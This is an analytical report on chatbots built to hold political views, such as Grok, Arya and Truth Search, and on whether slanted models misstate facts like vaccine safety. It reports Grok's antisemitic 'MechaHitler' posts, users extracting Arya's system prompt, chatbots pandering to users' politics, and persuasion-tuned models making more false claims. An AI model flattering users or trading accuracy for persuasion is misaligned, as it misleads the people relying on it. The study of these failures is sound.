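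Retraining should also be the most consistent method, since the new viewpoint is part of the model in every conversation. Chen and colleagues found that the viewpoint spreads to topics outside the training data. A restricted list of sources affects answers only when the model searches, and steering works better on some topics than others. Adaptation makes a chatbot less consistent, because two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

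Training may also do more than instructions to help a model keep its assigned viewpoint when a user disagrees. Fu and colleagues found that giving models personas left the user's influence on them almost unchanged, while Elbouanani and colleagues found that training a model on Grokipedia changed whose arguments it accepted. But the two experiments used different models and measures, and neither compared an instructed model with a retrained one.

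## Do chatbots built to hold political views actually hold them?

Researchers have tested Grok, Arya and Truth Search, three chatbots whose makers offer them as alternatives to left-leaning ones. Each has given some conservative answers or cited conservative sources, but none has appeared conservative in every kind of test. The companies used different methods and disclose different amounts about those methods.

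| Product | Maker | Underlying model | How the maker sets the viewpoint | What the maker promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Elon Musk's xAI | xAI's own models | System prompts, and probably training | "Political neutrality" and truth-seeking, without "woke" bias |
| Arya | Gab | Not public | Instructions in 2024, current method not public | "Christian values and conservative principles" |
| Truth Search | Truth Social | Perplexity's answer engine | Choice of sources | An alternative to liberal chatbots |

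### Grok in 2025

Musk launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, but it did not start out conservative. Rozado's tests of 24 assistants placed it left of centre, along with most of the others, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. Rozado suggested that developers may have trained other models on text written by ChatGPT, which would have passed on ChatGPT's political lean.

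In 2025, xAI tried to change Grok's answers by editing its system prompt. The New York Times measured the effect with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters queried Grok through its developer interface, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

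One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the instructions of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June, the public version told a user on X, Musk's social network, that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Several studies support this, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the instructions of 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

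Musk made a similar promise in July, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". "Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote. "Will fix in the morning." The next day, Grok's answer was "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep the population from shrinking. Brookings thinks fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's changes, while Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* attributes the new answer to the system prompt. An overnight change is easier to make with a prompt, but xAI could have used both methods.

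Changing Grok's politics as a whole was much harder. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Some of the leftward movement may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Even so, instructions meant to make Grok less "woke" had not moved it consistently in one direction.

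#### The "politically incorrect" instruction

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Some of the answers that followed were ordinary partisan claims. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation.

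On the same day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. According to *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the posts began after a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name mocked children killed in a Texas flood. A user then asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem. xAI temporarily took Grok offline and apologised.

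Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The experts Czopek interviewed put more weight on the instructions and on the posts from X in Grok's training data. These explanations are compatible, because the instruction removed a restraint, users wrote provocative prompts, and the training data included plenty of antisemitic material to imitate. "Politically incorrect" is also vague. Musk may have meant frank criticism of progressive ideas, but many people on X use the phrase to excuse bigotry, and a model learns a phrase's meaning from how people use it.

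xAI removed the instruction and on 11 July told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July, it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The effect on individual answers could be abrupt. The Times found that Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite" on 8 July, but by 11 July it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Later changes brought Grok closer to neutrality, according to Digital Watch.

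People inside xAI also changed Grok's prompt without approval. In February 2025, an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In May, another unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or taxes. Any employee who can edit the prompt can change the chatbot's politics in minutes, just as the company can. After the May edit, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review.

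The strongest evidence that Grok's instructions caused its slant is "Unprompted Grok", a version xAI sold to businesses without those instructions. Its answers to the same political questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. In mid-2025, Grok's viewpoint therefore seems to have come mainly from its instructions rather than the underlying model.

### Grok in 2026

More recent tests suggest that this has changed. In the Post's June 2026 test, Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers, a smaller share than any other model except Gemini. It also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. On transgender rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention because this matches Musk's public position.

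The Post's reporters used their own system prompt, so xAI's published instructions for the consumer chatbot don't explain that answer. The Swedish team, Bruinsma and colleagues, also reached Grok through a programming interface and found that it differed most clearly from other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), while the other five models averaged −0.03.

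Grok's answers on gender also show that it does not simply agree with whatever the request proposes. It leaned against introducing a third legal gender but wrote almost entirely in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, with a score of +1.92. Both positions are conservative, although only the second supports the proposal.

These results suggest that xAI has trained some conservative positions into the model since 2025, although it could also be adding instructions that outside developers can't see. Timoneda's results, described in the last section, partly support this. Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. But Grok's average position stayed about the same, so the change was in how it treated different users.

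Grok comes out right of centre on some tests but not on others. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because some studies group Grok with the left-leaning majority of models and another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. The version of Grok that Brookings tested scored clearly further right on the Political Compass Test than Grok had in Rozado's study, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's 16-question quiz.

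The choice of topics probably explains much of this disagreement. A test with many questions about migration and gender will place Grok further right than one about healthcare and taxes. Grok's instructions may also affect its scores. *Don't Change My View*, a 2025 paper on auditing ideological bias, reprints a Grok 4 system prompt that allows the model to ignore a user's restrictions when a political question forces "a certain format or partisan response", as multiple-choice questions do. If that prompt was in use when Brookings quizzed Grok, the scores partly measure how Grok applied this rule.

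xAI has also used its model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which gives a better idea of its slant in long texts. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of 1,022 American politicians with Wikipedia's. On average, Grokipedia's versions moved Republicans to the right and left Democrats where they were. This isn't what a uniform conservative slant would produce, since that would also change how the encyclopedia describes Democrats.

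Grokipedia introduces one politician as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labeled the author of this sentence as a supporter of conservatives and the author of Wikipedia's version as not one, both with near certainty. But the phrase could be an accurate description of the politician's record. The average over many biographies is more informative than the classifier's confidence about one sentence, though it could have the same problem if Grokipedia simply includes more about Republicans' conservative positions.

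### Arya

Gab has a clearer political aim than xAI. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* quotes Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, as writing in July 2025 that no other model consistently scored in the "right-wing quadrant" of the Political Compass. According to the same page, Gab has published nothing about how it trained or fine-tuned the chatbot.

At least part of the viewpoint of Gab's chatbot Arya originally came from its instructions. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that when Gab launched its chatbots in early 2024, people got Arya to reveal its system prompt, which told it what to believe about politics, history and vaccines. It is unknown whether Gab still relies on such a prompt or has since trained the views into the model.

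#### A conservative score from unstable answers

Results from Brookings in late 2025 supported Torba's claim. Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both the economic and social scales of the Political Compass Test. Its answers to Pew's quiz put it in the group furthest to the right, "faith and flag conservative". On a scale from 0 to 100, it rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot refused to answer or gave both parties 50.

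But Arya often changed its answers. Brookings asked every question three times, in new chat windows, and Arya's responses differed on 34 of the 80 questions (42.5 percent). Sometimes it gave three different answers. It also garbled its wording, writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree".

A model can be this inconsistent and still have a strong lean. Suppose there are only two possible answers to each question and Arya picks its favourite with probability p. The chance of getting the same answer three times is:

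$$p^3 + (1-p)^3$$

Arya gave the same answer all three times on 57.5 percent of the questions. If each question had two options, Arya would have given its more likely answer about 83 percent of the time. Brookings entered the most frequent of the three answers into the quiz, which would be the more likely one about 92 percent of the time. This made Arya look more consistent than it would to a person who asks once. The real quizzes usually offer more than two options, and a switch from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change even though both answers are on the same side. The 42.5 percent of questions on which Arya's answers varied is therefore not a measure of how often it switched from right to left.

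#### Left-leaning arguments in the Post's test

In June 2026, by contrast, the Post found that half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Schaul reports that left-leaning arguments outnumbered right-leaning ones by 12 to 1. If both figures refer to one-sided answers, about 4 percent of answers were entirely right-leaning, and the remaining 46 percent gave both sides or neither. Arya would still have been less one-sided than the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, but very different from the chatbot that Gab advertises.

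Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the Post tested Arya without Gab's instructions. Brookings used the paid product, with whatever system prompt Gab supplies. The Post used a programming interface and supplied its own prompt, which didn't mention politics. If Arya's conservatism still comes mainly from Gab's instructions, the Post may have tested a model with the usual left-of-centre lean. In 2025, Grok was much more neutral without its instructions than with them. But no published test compares Arya with and without Gab's prompt, and Gab may add instructions to the programming interface too.

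The Post's prompt may also have made the answers more one-sided. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, published on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found similar results under the Post's conditions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 62 percent of its answers without the 30-word limit, and in 34 percent without any system prompt. Claude's share fell from 38 percent under the Post's conditions to 17 percent without the word limit and 9 percent without a system prompt. The prompt told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the word "essay" may have encouraged them to argue for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error.

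This could explain why Arya gave so few balanced answers. It does less to explain why the one-sided answers leaned left, because a firmly conservative model with space for only one argument should give a conservative one.

Some answers that the Post counted as left-leaning may be ones that most conservatives would give. For example, if Arya had opposed conquering foreign territory for resources, that answer would have counted as left-leaning, although many Republicans would agree with it. The replication therefore kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Judging by the number of remaining responses, 19 of the 30 questions met this test. On those questions, without a system prompt, 16 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only, compared with zero for Claude.

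If Arya gave left-only answers to all 11 of those questions, they would make up most of its total of about 15. Nobody has checked, because the replication didn't include Arya or Grok. Anyone with the Post's published data could check by counting Arya's left-only answers to the other 19 questions.

The difference between a quiz and free text probably matters too. A quiz makes the model pick a side, so a slight preference for the conservative option on most questions is enough to produce a conservative score. In free text, the same model can mention both sides or write what is most common in its training data. *PoliTune* and the work of Chen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change free text as well as quiz answers, so a gap of this size would suggest that Gab's method was shallow. Testing this would require giving Arya the same questions in both formats.

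Gab could also have replaced the underlying model between the two tests. Evidence from the first half of 2026 makes a general move to the centre less likely. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) gave ten chatbots prompts containing antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas in multi-turn conversations. They rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, meaning that the responses could contribute to radicalisation, compared with about one in 30 for mainstream models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so Arya gave its extreme responses no more than months before the Post's test.

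This result doesn't prove that Arya has a far-right default, because the simulated users brought up the extremist ideas. A model without safeguards that agrees with everyone would also do badly. The questions in the Post's test contained no such cues, so a very agreeable model could produce both results. Dukić and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by also having simulated users express extreme left-wing views.

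A small experiment could mostly settle whether Arya's conservative answers come from Gab's instructions or from the question format. Researchers could ask one version of Arya the same questions in Gab's app and through the programming interface, both as a quiz and as free text. If Arya gave conservative answers in both formats in the app but in neither through the interface, Gab's instructions would be the cause. If, in both the app and the interface, it gave conservative answers to the quiz but not in free text, the format would be the cause.

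### Truth Search

Truth Social took the simplest approach. It built Truth Search on Perplexity, an answer engine that searches the web and writes a summary with citations, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned the model to be conservative. The main change seemed to be the sources. As the first section described, the chatbot cited only a handful of conservative outlets and still scored left of centre. Pew's quiz placed it in the "outsider left", a group of mostly young liberals who are dissatisfied with the Democratic Party.

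Truth Search's citations often had little to do with the question. When Brookings asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited one article about public broadcasting and others about education, Trump at the United Nations, the congressional committee on the 6 January 2021 attack, and the Chinese Communist Party. An article about the United Nations gives a model no argument against funding broadcasters, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training.

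This makes Truth Search a weak test of source restriction in general. Salari and colleagues' work on retrieved texts suggests that relevant conservative articles might have changed its answers. The results come from quiz questions in late 2025, and there is little evidence about how Truth Search handles the current-affairs questions people would normally ask it.

### Progressive and Chinese models

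None of these tests included a chatbot sold specifically to progressives. The nearest equivalent is LeftWingGPT, which Rozado made for research. Most models already lean left in American tests, which would make a progressive company's task easier in one respect but its success harder to measure. If its chatbot scored left of centre, researchers would need to compare it with the unmodified model to know whether the company had changed anything.

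Chinese models are a different case because the pressure on them comes from a government. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules are meant to protect the state and the Communist Party from criticism. This has little to do with the issues on a left–right test, such as whether Americans should pay higher taxes, so the test could miss the rules' effect completely.

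DeepSeek's model looked like a left-leaning Western one in the Post's test, and its positions in the Swedish study closely resembled those of Claude, Gemini and the French company Mistral's model. It refused to answer more often than the others, but only 2.9 percent of the time. It also returned 1,720 blank responses. All but one of those came from running out of the allotted length, so a technical limit is a better explanation than censorship. To detect state influence, researchers would have to ask about subjects such as Taiwan's status or the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and compare the answers with those of models from other countries.

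Chinese models aren't the only ones that refuse to criticise China's leader. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about the leader of China, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince (reported in Tang, 2026, *Meta Oversight Board study*). Timoneda cites an earlier study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Researchers therefore need to compare Chinese models with Western ones before they attribute a refusal to Chinese law.

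Perplexity tried to undo the Chinese restrictions in early 2025 with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it retrained to answer questions the original avoided. That goal is narrower than giving a model a political outlook. A developer can list the forbidden subjects, train the model on good answers about them and check whether the refusals stop. A model could pass that check and still describe those subjects in the Chinese government's terms. None of the political tests described here covered R1 1776, and there is little evidence about how much its answers changed.

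### How reliably can a developer get the viewpoint it wants?

A developer can change a particular answer quickly and fairly reliably, as Musk did with the question about Western civilisation. Developers can also move a model in a general direction. Grok is now to the right of most competitors on several topics, and the version of Arya that customers use scores as conservative on quizzes. No company has yet demonstrated a chatbot that gives its advertised viewpoint on most topics, in both quizzes and free text, and gives it again when someone repeats the question.

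The fine-tuning experiments looked more successful than xAI's efforts, partly because the researchers had an easier task. Rozado and the PoliTune team chose a clear political target and then tested for it, often with the same kind of quiz. Journalists and researchers test companies' chatbots with different questions and may bypass the product's instructions. xAI also has a less definite target. It promises neutrality while its owner complains about progressive answers, so a shift to the right can be seen as a broken promise or as a partial correction.

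Instructions are the least dependable way to give a chatbot a viewpoint that has to hold on every subject. Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that AI systems told how to behave "don't always listen" (*The chat-bot culture wars are here*). In July 2025, the same few sentences of instructions left many of Grok's social views unchanged or moved them further left, and also contributed to its praise of Hitler. For a developer who wanted a conventional conservative chatbot, that was too little change on some subjects and far too much on others.

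A viewpoint trained into a model should hold more consistently than one given through instructions. Grok's 2026 answers on gender and migration fit this expectation, but they cover only a few topics, and xAI hasn't disclosed what it changed. A company that wants to sell a conservative or progressive chatbot will probably need both training and instructions, and should test it with open questions as well as quizzes. Current evidence suggests that such a chatbot will take its advertised side more often than an ordinary chatbot would, but may not do so on a given question.

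## Do models with a political viewpoint misstate facts such as vaccine safety?

A model can hold a political viewpoint without getting facts wrong. A conservative and a progressive chatbot could agree that vaccines don't cause autism and still disagree about whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. But some ways of giving a model a viewpoint can make it less accurate. The model may learn false claims along with opinions, or search only outlets that omit relevant facts. It may also change the facts it states to suit the user, or learn to put winning arguments ahead of accuracy.

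Vaccine safety is a good test because the scientific answer is clear but the American government's answer has changed.

### Vaccines, autism and the CDC's new page

In November 2025, a World Health Organization (WHO) committee of independent experts on vaccine safety reviewed claims that vaccines containing thiomersal, a mercury-based preservative, raise the risk of autism and that vaccines in general contribute to it, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. The committee examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and found no causal link, UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports. It had reached the same conclusion several times between 2002 and 2012, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025).

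Eight days before the committee met, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had replaced its page on autism and vaccines. The CDC answers to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines. The new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that no research has completely excluded a link with infant vaccines. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* concludes that the new page itself is misleading.

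No study could meet that standard. Suppose researchers find that autism is 0.98 times as common in vaccinated children as in unvaccinated ones, with a margin of error from 0.90 to 1.07. This makes an increase of more than 7 percent unlikely, but it can't exclude an increase of 1 percent. A larger study would narrow the range but could not reduce it to zero.

Some of the page's statements are accurate. The CDC correctly quotes a 2012 review that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link for vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It also acknowledges that reviewers found strong evidence of no association for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but then gives reasons to doubt the underlying studies.

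Elsewhere, the agency is more selective. It cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk from aluminium in vaccines, but picks out one result from the supplementary material, a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. A study that makes many comparisons will usually produce some alarming results by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, the probability of at least one result being significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

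OpenAI uses the term "asymmetric coverage" for political bias, but it also fits this page well. A reader can form a false belief from the page's mostly true sentences, and so can someone who reads a chatbot's faithful summary of it.

The page also contradicts itself. It still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk, but in September 2026 its text still called that claim not evidence-based. The original footnote said the CDC had kept the heading only because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the Republican senator who chairs the health committee, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025). By September 2026, the footnote instead said that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism. This may be one of the July changes after which Cassidy agreed to support the nominee for CDC director, according to Funk's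 *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026).

#### What a model should do when an official source is wrong

A chatbot that repeats what official health agencies publish now gives contradictory answers, though this was once a reasonable shortcut. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, other pages from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still stated that studies showed no link, according to Disability Scoop. The answer could also depend on whether the chatbot searched the web, because a model trained only on text from before the change would have learned the CDC's old position but could find the new one with a search tool.

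A better rule, from OpenAI's Model Spec, is to follow the best-supported evidence on factual questions. When a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should answer that researchers have looked for a link and not found one. It should add that the CDC now takes a different position and explain why that position is wrong. Otherwise, a parent who later found the CDC's page might think the chatbot had hidden it. Giving the CDC and WHO equal weight would wrongly suggest that the evidence is evenly divided.

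Which vaccines the federal government recommends is a question about policy, so the correct answer is the government's current list, even if the reasons for it are poor. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines in August 2026 and publicly blamed them for rising autism, although Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link. Brown's *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026) reports that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for advice, and that some are writing their own guidance. A chatbot should therefore say whose recommendation it is giving.

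### False claims in the training text

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the words in its training text, whether they express a value or a factual claim. For example, training on the sentence "The state shouldn't force parents to vaccinate their children, because vaccines cause autism" makes the model more likely to state both the opinion and the false claim.

The chatbot Neo-LLM is an extreme example. It was trained on more than 100,000 articles from Natural News, a far-right conspiracy site founded by Mike Adams, according to Futurism's *Anti-Vaxx Bots*, which relies on a report by the Australian outlet Crikey. VICE's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories* says Adams created the chatbot to persuade people such as hesitant parents not to vaccinate their children. Greece Fact Check says Adams's supporters trained it.

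Adams announced the project in late 2023 as a free model that people could download and use offline, out of reach of "Big Tech, Big Government and Big Pharma" (quoted in Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024*, 2023). Errors in downloaded copies are hard to correct because nobody can withdraw or update a copy on someone else's computer. Futurism reports that Neo-LLM's promotional videos have had tens of thousands of views, though it is unclear how many people have downloaded the model.

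Adams's company Brighteon also offers a chatbot called Enoch, which it advertised as the only AI "trained on reality". The advertisement's sample prompt was "Explain in detail why climate change is a junk science hoax." Enoch agreed and accused climate scientists of manipulating data. Because the prompt asked for that conclusion, the advertisement shows what the company considers a good answer, but not how Enoch would answer a neutral question about the climate. In October 2025, Brighteon (2025) announced a new version with a "wellness" coach for questions about people's health.

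A vaccine opponent can also present a chatbot's answer as if it came from an independent authority. Vaxopedia's *Misinformation About Vaccines and Autism Using AI* (2024) discusses a man who did this with an answer about vaccines and autism from his own chatbot, and suggests asking him which sources the chatbot used.

Neo-LLM and Enoch aren't evidence that training on conservative text in general makes a model wrong about vaccines. Rozado trained his second RightWingGPT partly on *National Review* and books by Thomas Sowell, which probably contain far fewer false health claims than Natural News. Opposition to vaccines also isn't a standard conservative position. CBS News reported that Trump's pollsters warned that anti-vaccine rhetoric could hurt Republicans in the midterms.

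#### False claims in the instructions

An operator can also put false claims into a system prompt. Gilbert reported that Gab's early instructions to Arya specified what it should believe about vaccines. In 2024, Arya answered that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and that climate change was not real. Both claims are false, and a developer can build a conservative chatbot without them. The model could argue for lower energy taxes while accepting that the climate is warming.

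Telling a model to adopt a political persona may make it more receptive to manipulative language, even if the instruction contains no factual claims. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. When the models answered as a typical social media user, these tweets scored 2.10 on average and the plain ones 2.92. The gap was similar with a left-leaning persona, at 2.41 for the manipulative tweets and 3.36 for the plain ones. With a right-leaning persona, both kinds scored 3.43.

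On excerpts from news articles, the right-leaning persona slightly preferred the manipulative text and the left-leaning persona slightly preferred the plain text. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, because whether a text is manipulative doesn't determine whether it is true. The manipulative tweets might also have contained more right-leaning opinions than the plain ones. The models may have been imitating a stereotype of how right-wing people behave online.

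### Two fact-checkers with different sources

Slanted sources are a subtler problem, because each article may be accurate but omit information the model needs. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured the effect by building two fact-checking bots from the same model, GPT-5.1. The left bot searched outlets such as *The Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones*, and the right bot searched outlets such as Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Each also had a system prompt telling it to reflect its side's principles.

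Across two studies, 705 Americans each rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, talked to a bot about each one, and rated it again. The bots had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. In the first study, 412 people checked four headlines with each of two bots. In the second, 293 people chose one bot to check all eight. The headlines came from a set of 132, half of them false, with equal numbers favourable to each party.

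Both bots labelled most headlines correctly. Depending on the study, the left bot correctly labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and 90 to 91 percent of false ones, while the right bot correctly labelled 80 to 86 percent of true headlines and 85 to 91 percent of false ones. Out of 20 true headlines, the right bot would fail to confirm about three or four and the left bot about two.

The right bot may have done worse because its outlets hadn't covered some of the true stories. If so, a larger list of conservative outlets might improve its accuracy without changing its viewpoint. But He and colleagues changed the sources and the instructions together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Without a bot that had unrestricted sources, they also couldn't measure how much each restriction reduced accuracy.

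The experiment probably understates how much damage slanted sources can do. The team told both bots to cite one or two fact-checking sites, such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check, if possible. All the false headlines came from such sites, so a bot could often look up the answer there. A company that wants to please a partisan audience might leave those sites out, particularly if its customers distrust them.

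People mostly chose the bot that matched their politics, though liberals did so more often than conservatives. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right bot. People saw examples of the outlets each bot used but were not told outright that the bots were liberal or conservative.

The bots' errors mattered because people believed them. The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

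| Headline | Bot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust in the headline about as much as a correct one increased it. Wrong verdicts on false headlines had a smaller effect, which was barely statistically significant in the second study. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust too, and in the first study it did so even for true headlines, so a bot can mislead people just by failing to find a source.

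People's trust moved in the direction of the verdict even when they disagreed with the bot's politics. The main exception was a small effect in the first study. When a true headline was far from a person's own politics, a politically distant bot increased trust in it less than a more moderate bot did. This partly supports the idea that people more readily accept unwelcome facts from a source they don't see as an opponent. But a bot on the person's own side did not do significantly better than a distant one, so the result favours moderate fact-checkers more than partisan ones.

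### Changing the facts to suit the user

A chatbot with no assigned viewpoint can still give different versions of the facts to people with different politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other models played users with varied political personas. Over several turns, these simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology.

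The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. Depending on the user, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. In some conversations, the chatbots then encouraged users to act on those views.

The 60 to 90 percent range covers all three topics, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot moved towards a user's view on vaccines. A chatbot can also do that without endorsing a falsehood. For example, it could begin with "Studies have found no link between vaccines and autism" and later tell a sceptical parent, "I understand why the number of vaccines worries you", which would be harmless and probably kind. But if it told the parent that "the question remains open", it would have changed its account of the evidence.

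In Timoneda's experiment, most of the assistants held firm on climate change, which suggests that models can resist this pressure on well-established facts. But his users stated their views openly, whereas users in *AI Pandering* revealed theirs indirectly. A model might hold firm when a user openly denies a fact but still gradually soften its wording over a friendly conversation.

A better test would have every simulated user ask the same factual question at the end of the conversation, such as "How confident are scientists that vaccines don't cause autism?" Researchers could then compare the chatbot's answers with the evidence as well as with the user's views. If the chatbot gave worried and confident parents the same answer in different tones, it would be adapting only its manner.

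### Training a model to persuade

A viewpoint model may also become less accurate because its developer wants it to win arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the minds of British adults on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. A separate model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

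Overall, 81 percent of the claims were more accurate than inaccurate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which was 27 percent more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62 percent, compared with 78 percent for other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

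Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model had no separate score for accuracy, so the chatbot could send a false reply if that reply had the highest predicted effect.

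The number of errors can rise faster than the error rate, because persuasive models also make more claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, a conversation contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 percent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Across the whole study, the average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

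These errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the team accounted for the total number of claims. A developer could therefore try to remove the false claims without expecting the model to become much less persuasive.

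Unlike the reward model, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and had no significant effect on persuasion. One possible reason is that some of the example conversations came from stronger models. This is encouraging for developers of viewpoint models because it suggests that a model can learn from one-sided arguments without becoming less accurate, if the examples are good.

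These averages combine arguments for left- and right-leaning positions on a politically balanced set of issues, so they don't show whether either side's arguments contained more errors. They also come from models that were trying to persuade people. There is less reason to expect many doubtful statistics from a conservative chatbot that explains its view when asked than from one whose operator rewards it for changing people's minds.

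### Grok on vaccines and climate

The evidence is mixed on whether Grok is consistently worse than its competitors on vaccines, which would be expected if a right-leaning viewpoint always made a model wrong about science. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 health questions on topics prone to misinformation, and two experts rated each answer. The experts judged 49.6 percent of the answers at least somewhat problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

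Vaccines were among the topics the chatbots handled best. Epocrates reports that experts found 11 of the five chatbots' 50 vaccine answers (22 percent) problematic. That is still a high rate for answers parents may use to make decisions, but the figure combines Grok's answers with those of ordinary chatbots.

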